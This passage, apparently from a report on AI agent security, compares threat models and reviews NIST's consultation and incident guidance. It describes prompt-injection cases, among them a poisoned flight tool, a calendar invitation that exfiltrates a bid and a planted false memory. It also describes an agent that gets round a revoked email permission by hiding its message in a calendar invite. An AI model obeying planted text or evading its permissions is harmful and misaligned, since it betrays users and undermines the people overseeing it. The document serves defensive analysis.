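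The agent could instead request each permission when it needs it, but hostile text can make an unnecessary permission seem necessary. If an email says that the missing invoice is in the finance director's folder, a request to open that folder will look reasonable. Someone has to judge whether the task requires that access, and a model making that judgement may have read the same email and been misled by it.

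Even the right permission may be too broad. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For example, a credential for sending email lets an agent send an invoice to a thief as well as to a customer.

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a framework in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and creates a temporary agent for each task. Another component gives the temporary agent only the data it seems to need, and the system discards that agent afterwards. In their example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to authorise a fraudulent $500 payment. An agent that is only comparing flights doesn't need the user's card details, so it should not have them and should be unable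 to make the payment.

The case is harder when the agent needs the card to book the flight. AgentSandbox learns from the results of earlier tasks how much data to release, but what it learns can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore add fixed rules that check every message to and from the outside world. Those rules have to be simple enough to write in advance, which brings back part of the original problem.

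Li and colleagues also warn that detailed permissions are hard to write and maintain. They suggest giving agents roles, as companies do with employees, and limiting the total risk an agent can take. For example, an accounts agent might be allowed to choose any approved supplier but need permission to spend more than $2,000 in a day. This limits the loss without requiring anyone to predict each step the agent will take, although an attacker can still steal up to $2,000 each day.

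### What a remedy reveals about the cause

Supporters of the amplification view can point out that removing an agent's email tool stops it from emailing stolen data, even though the model is unchanged. Supporters of the new-class view can reply that the most reliable defences are in the permissions, the interpreter and the connections between agents, so that is where the flaw must be.

The success of a defence doesn't show what kind of weakness it protects against. A backup restores files whether they were lost to a fire, a theft or a ransomware attack. Similarly, preventing an agent from taking an action avoids the harm that action could do, whether the cause is a prompt injection, a software bug or a misread request. Defences outside the model also protect chatbots, so their success doesn't show that agents have a new kind of flaw.

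A better method is to remove one suspected cause, keep everything else the same and see which attacks still work. Peters-Gill and colleagues came close to this when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5 in the same teams. The success rate of the same attacks fell from 36.1 per cent to zero. The two models differ in many ways, but the result is good evidence that much of the weakness was in the model.

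In tests on a team of agents, CaMeL prevented tool output from directly changing the plan of the agent that received it, but some attacks on the team still worked. They stopped when the researchers separated instructions from data in the messages between agents, so the way the agents were connected was one of the causes. A model used alone for text has no such connection, which supports the view that agents create a new class of vulnerability compared with models. The vulnerability isn't new to computing, though, because the same mistake, pasting untrusted text into a command, causes SQL injection.

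None of these remedies reliably corrects a bad choice by an uncompromised agent. If a CaMeL planner misreads the request to delete emails, the interpreter will follow the plan and delete all 680 of them. Because the plan is a program, the user could read it first and might notice the error. A fixed plan would also have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face by trial and error, because they couldn't have added new steps after each failure. But it would have made them much worse at the hacking test they were taking, which required them to explore.

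## How threat models for agents should be scoped

A threat model records what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, through which routes it expects an attack, and what it has decided to leave out. A company that deploys an agent needs a threat model whether or not researchers agree on what counts as a new class of vulnerability, but its own view of that question will affect what it leaves out. Governments also have to choose what to leave out when they write guidance.

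### What the US government asked

CAISI, which is part of NIST, opened its consultation on 8 January 2026 with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faults in checking passwords or managing memory. It concentrated on "novel risks" from putting a machine learning model inside an agent, and divided them into three kinds:

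- attacks through data that a model reads during training or use, including indirect prompt injection
- backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model
- harmful behaviour by an uncompromised model

The new-class view fits this list least well. One agent's false claim of authority to another could count as hostile data, but that description doesn't cover the missing check that lets the claim succeed. NIST did ask separately about threats that affect only multi-agent systems.

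In the consultation's first question, NIST asked for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems". The answers can't show whether agents amplify known weaknesses or create new ones, because prompt injection differs from traditional software flaws even when the target is a chatbot. That would have required asking how agents differ from language models that don't act. Only one question made that comparison, and it was about patching and updating. It wasn't among the nine questions that NIST asked busy respondents to answer first.

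NIST also described the cause of these risks in two ways. According to the notice, they "arise from the use of machine learning models embedded within AI agent systems". Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* said they "arise when combining AI model outputs with the functionality of software systems". The first wording fits the amplification view and the second the new-class view, though NIST may not have intended a difference.

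The consultation covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This excluded ordinary chatbots, but it would also exclude some versions of an assistant in one of Anthropic's examples, which could work out colleagues' salaries. The assistant would be out of scope if it could only read documents and answer questions, but in scope if its owner let it send email, although the harm to those colleagues would be the same.

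### What the replies agreed on

NIST published its own summary of the replies in May 2026 as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, that concerns about these threats discourage organisations from adopting agents, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

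The agreement that agents bring something new is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who thinks agents amplify known weaknesses could name prompt injection and be counted as agreeing.

Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, read more than 80 filings. In *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), they summarise the most common position as "Don't build a new regime — extend the existing one." Amazon, Microsoft and many others want NIST to add supplements about agents to its existing frameworks.

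Yet the same filings treat agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots. The usual reason is that agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and long sequences of actions at machine speed. This comparison is necessary to argue that agents create a new class of vulnerability, but listing their features doesn't show which vulnerabilities those features cause.

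A respondent can believe, without contradiction, that the threats are new and that the old frameworks are still adequate. For example, a supplement to those frameworks could keep the rule of least privilege and explain how to apply it to agents.

Individual replies also show that whether a respondent thinks agent risks are new doesn't determine what rules it wants. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, accepts that agents face risks unlike those of traditional software, including indirect prompt injection and interactions between agents, but it opposes prescriptive rules. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, asks for more guidance on how agents should get access to tools and how several agents should interact securely.

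The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US national security think tank, comes closer to the amplification view. Its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with bad instructions can do far more damage if it has access to email or bank accounts. FDD considers the method new but traces the principle to "reflexive control", a Cold War tactic of tricking people into acting against their own interests while they believe they are serving them.

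Many of the filings come from respondents that sell agents or products for securing them, so the filings are not a sample of neutral expert opinion. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity as the foundation of a standard. They add that a voluntary standard rarely stays voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers may come to expect it. A trade group for app developers warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. A wider threat model therefore burdens companies even when no law requires them to follow it.

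### The gaps between NIST's documents

Anthropic used its reply to show that harm from an uncompromised agent falls between five existing NIST documents.

| Document | Subject | What it leaves out, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning systems | Failures that come from design flaws and not from an adversary |
| AI 800-1 (draft) | Misuse of powerful models | Accidental harm to public safety |
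| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned or badly specified goals, which the first draft included and the final version dropped |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 | Responding to cybersecurity incidents | Incidents without an attacker (all seven of its examples begin with "an attacker") |

Anthropic considers each of these limits reasonable for the document it appears in. But an organisation could follow all five documents and never plan for an agent that uses a valid login to pursue the wrong goal. SP 800-61's detection advice focuses on signs such as unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic, and an agent working within its permissions may produce none of them.

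The change to AI 600-1 is the most striking item because NIST wrote the missing words in April 2024 and removed them by July. Anthropic doesn't give NIST's reason, so we can't conclude from the deletion that NIST thought the risk unimportant. By January 2026, two months before Anthropic described the gap, NIST was asking about uncompromised models in a consultation.

Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in how governments classify the harm agents cause. But its claim about SP 800-61 is easy to check against the document, and Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft also told NIST that the existing definition of an incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Anthropic asks for a shared vocabulary rather than a strict test, because whether an action was a failure often depends on what the user wanted and what happened next.

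### Guidance since the consultation

NIST began a separate programme on agent standards while the consultation was still open. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it covers security, open protocols and how an agent proves its identity and authority.

On 16 October 2026, after the summer's incidents at AI laboratories, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices define a new kind of event, an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

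National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has placed on the task or on human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent hacks into another company.

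An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection or a backdoor as instructed, so it doesn't make the event a control incident. They have adopted much of the third view's threat model and separated it from those of the other two.

The separation is clear in principle but hard to apply during an emergency. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has sent 300 strange emails in ten minutes. The cause might be a hidden instruction or a misread request, and staff may need days to find out which. In either case, they need to cut off the agent's access immediately. The Hugging Face intrusion would also be hard to classify, because people could disagree about whether the other agents' messages came from an "adversarial source".

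TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices address the laboratories and not the organisations their agents break into. It also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host computer and network but omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. The second objection matters in practice because the owner of a mailbox can usually see its access logs but can't see the agent's reasoning if another company runs the agent.

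NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B could fill the gap Anthropic identified, but NIST has set no deadline for it.

The plan follows a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. They discussed why standard incident responses can fail, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A security team normally contains an intrusion by disconnecting the infected computer, but an agent may have access to several connected services, so the team may also have to revoke the agent's credentials.

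### Where researchers and checklists look

Threat models also depend on which attacks researchers have studied. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 screened records. It assigns each paper's main vulnerability to one of four layers of an agent: perception (what it takes in), brain (how it reasons), action (what it does with tools) and interaction (how it deals with other agents).

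Perception, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, accounted for 56 of the papers (66 per cent). Action, which includes tool misuse and escapes from isolated environments, accounted for four (4.7 per cent). Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that research doesn't match real-world risk. Their paper count alone can't establish this, because it doesn't measure how often each layer fails or how much harm follows. The method may also exaggerate the imbalance. It assigns each paper one main vulnerability, so a study of injected text that makes an agent misuse a tool might be counted only under perception, which is where the amplification view would place it. The search terms also included "prompt injection", which may have brought in more such papers.

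Drawing on its experience as a developer, Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the tools, the harness and the environment it runs in. It reports that most security evaluation focuses on the model, but thinks the harness and the environment matter more to the outcome because they determine what the agent can do after an attack on the model succeeds.

According to the survey, agents are insecure because of "architectural coupling", meaning that weak isolation lets a problem in one layer spread to the others. A hostile email might enter through the perception layer, change the agent's plan, make a tool send a file, and then mislead another agent that receives the file. A threat model that lists each part's risks separately could miss this sequence. The survey's explanation supports neither side of the dispute over whether agents create a new class of vulnerability, because the sequence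 starts with a known weakness and continues because of how developers connected the parts.

Companies can also start from OWASP's two lists of top risks, one for language model applications and one for agents. Prompt injection is first on the application list, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). A developer who adds memory to a chatbot may not think of it as an agent, and so may never consult the agent list, which includes memory poisoning. The lists are useful as reminders, but a company has to choose between them based on what its system can do, rather than what it is called.

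### One agent, three threat models

Suppose an architecture firm gives its director an agent that reads and sends email from her account and manages her calendar. The agent saves notes between sessions. It books meeting rooms through a tool that another company hosts, and it arranges meeting times with clients' scheduling agents.

The table gives a strict version of each view's threat model to make the differences easier to see. In practice, few supporters of the new-class view or the third view would leave out ordinary prompt injection.

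| | Amplification view | New-class view | The agent as a source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Emails, calendar entries and the director's ability to write in her own name | The agent's notes, its set of tools and the authority it holds or passes on | The result the director intended, and facts the agent could piece together |
| Adversaries | Anyone who can send her an email or invitation | The tool's supplier, the operator of another agent, anyone who can influence the notes | None |
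| Entry points | Emails, attachments, invitations and linked web pages | Tool descriptions and results, saved notes, messages from other agents | Ambiguous requests, blocked tasks and access wider than the task needs |
| Required tests | Hidden instructions at each entry point, adapted to this agent and repeated | A false note, a tool that changes after approval, a false claim of approval | Ambiguous or impossible tasks with no hostile text |

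#### Amplification

The first version covers a calendar invitation whose description tells the agent to send the firm's latest bid to an outside address. Attackers could realistically use invitations this way. Help Net Security describes an attack called GeminiJack, in which a company's data was sent to an outside server when Google's AI search retrieved instructions planted in Google documents or calendar entries.

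If 300 independent attacks through one entry point all fail, an architecture firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. Testing four entry points this way would take 1,200 attacks, and the firm has nobody to write them. It could rely on the supplier's tests if the supplier tested the model with email and calendar tools, since results from one kind of agent only partly predict results from another.

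An easier test is to assume the injection works. Someone at the firm gives the agent the attacker's instruction directly and checks whether any safeguard outside the model stops the bid from leaving the firm. Anthropic thinks deployers should ask how much damage a compromised agent could do, and this test shows them.

A threat model limited to injected instructions misses attacks that contain none. For example, an email falsely says that Tom Reed now represents one of a firm's clients and gives his address. The firm's agent saves this as a fact. Three weeks later, the director asks the agent to send a bid to the client's representative, and it sends the bid to Reed, who works for a competitor. A test that counts obeyed instructions would record no failure. Supporters of the amplification view could add accepting false statements to their list of known weaknesses, but they would also have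 to think of testing the agent three weeks after the email arrived.

#### New vulnerabilities

The new-class version of the threat model covers Reed because it treats the notes as an asset and requires testers to plant a false note and then run a later session. It also leads the firm to ask whether each note records its source.

The threat model also covers the room-booking tool. Anthropic notes that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect. Reviewing the tool only when the firm installs it is therefore not enough. A tester could approve a harmless copy, change its output to a request for the names of all attendees, and see what the agent does.

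For the scheduling agents, the tester could have a client's agent claim that the director's business partner has agreed to share her whole calendar. The firm's agent should check this with the partner or refuse. There may be no setting for this yet, since Anthropic describes permissions between agents as an unsolved problem. For example, developers haven't agreed on which permissions an agent should inherit when another agent passes it a task.

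In its strict form, this version omits the hostile invitation on the grounds that prompt injection is a known problem for the model's developer to solve. That would be a mistake, because Microsoft's testers still found indirect prompt injection the most reliable way to break in. This version also excludes unintended harm.

#### The agent itself

Before a holiday, the director turns off the agent's permission to send email. She then asks it to make sure the building contractor knows about a cancelled site visit. As in Anthropic's calendar example, the agent writes the message in the description of a calendar event and invites the contractor. If the firm is in a legal dispute with the contractor and its lawyer has to approve every message, the workaround could be expensive.

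To test for this, the firm would give the agent tasks that its permissions don't allow it to complete and see whether it stops, asks or looks for another way to complete them. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4 per cent of its turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. But it concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments, so the director can't tell from this figure whether her agent would have asked about the contractor.

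This test can also reveal a route that attackers could use. A firm that has read about the lethal trifecta might turn off email sending to keep stolen data from getting out. But an attacker's hidden instruction could make the agent put the bid in the description of an invitation and send it to an outside address, the same opening the agent found when it was only trying to be helpful. Requiring the director's approval for invitations to people outside the firm would make both problems less likely.

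On its own, the third version has no test for hidden instructions. A company that planned only for control incidents, as the October practices define them, would have the same gap.

### Ordinary flaws and the cost of a wider scope

None of the three versions covers a faulty password check on the page where the director logs in to the agent. NIST could reasonably leave such flaws out of its consultation because other guidance deals with them, but the firm has to include them in its threat model. An attacker who gets past the login controls the mailbox as completely as one who has hijacked the agent, and most recorded flaws in AI software are conventional ones like this.

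The combined list of threats is more than the firm can test. Anthropic suggests matching the effort to what an agent can reach, so that an agent confined to a scratch folder needs far less protection than one with write access to a company's working systems. For the director's agent, this means starting with the actions that would do the most damage and are hardest to undo, such as sending out a bid or deleting correspondence. The firm can then ask what could cause each action, including an outsider, a supplier, another agent, a misread request and an ordinary software bug, without having to decide which of these causes are new.

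One control may deal with several causes. Suppose the firm adds a rule, enforced outside the model, that bids can be sent by email or invitation only to addresses the director has entered herself. The rule would stop the agent from sending a bid to any other address, whether because of the hidden instruction in the invitation, the false note about Reed, a compromised booking tool that asked for the bid, or the agent's own mistake. It wouldn't stop someone who had logged in as the director, because that person could enter a new address.
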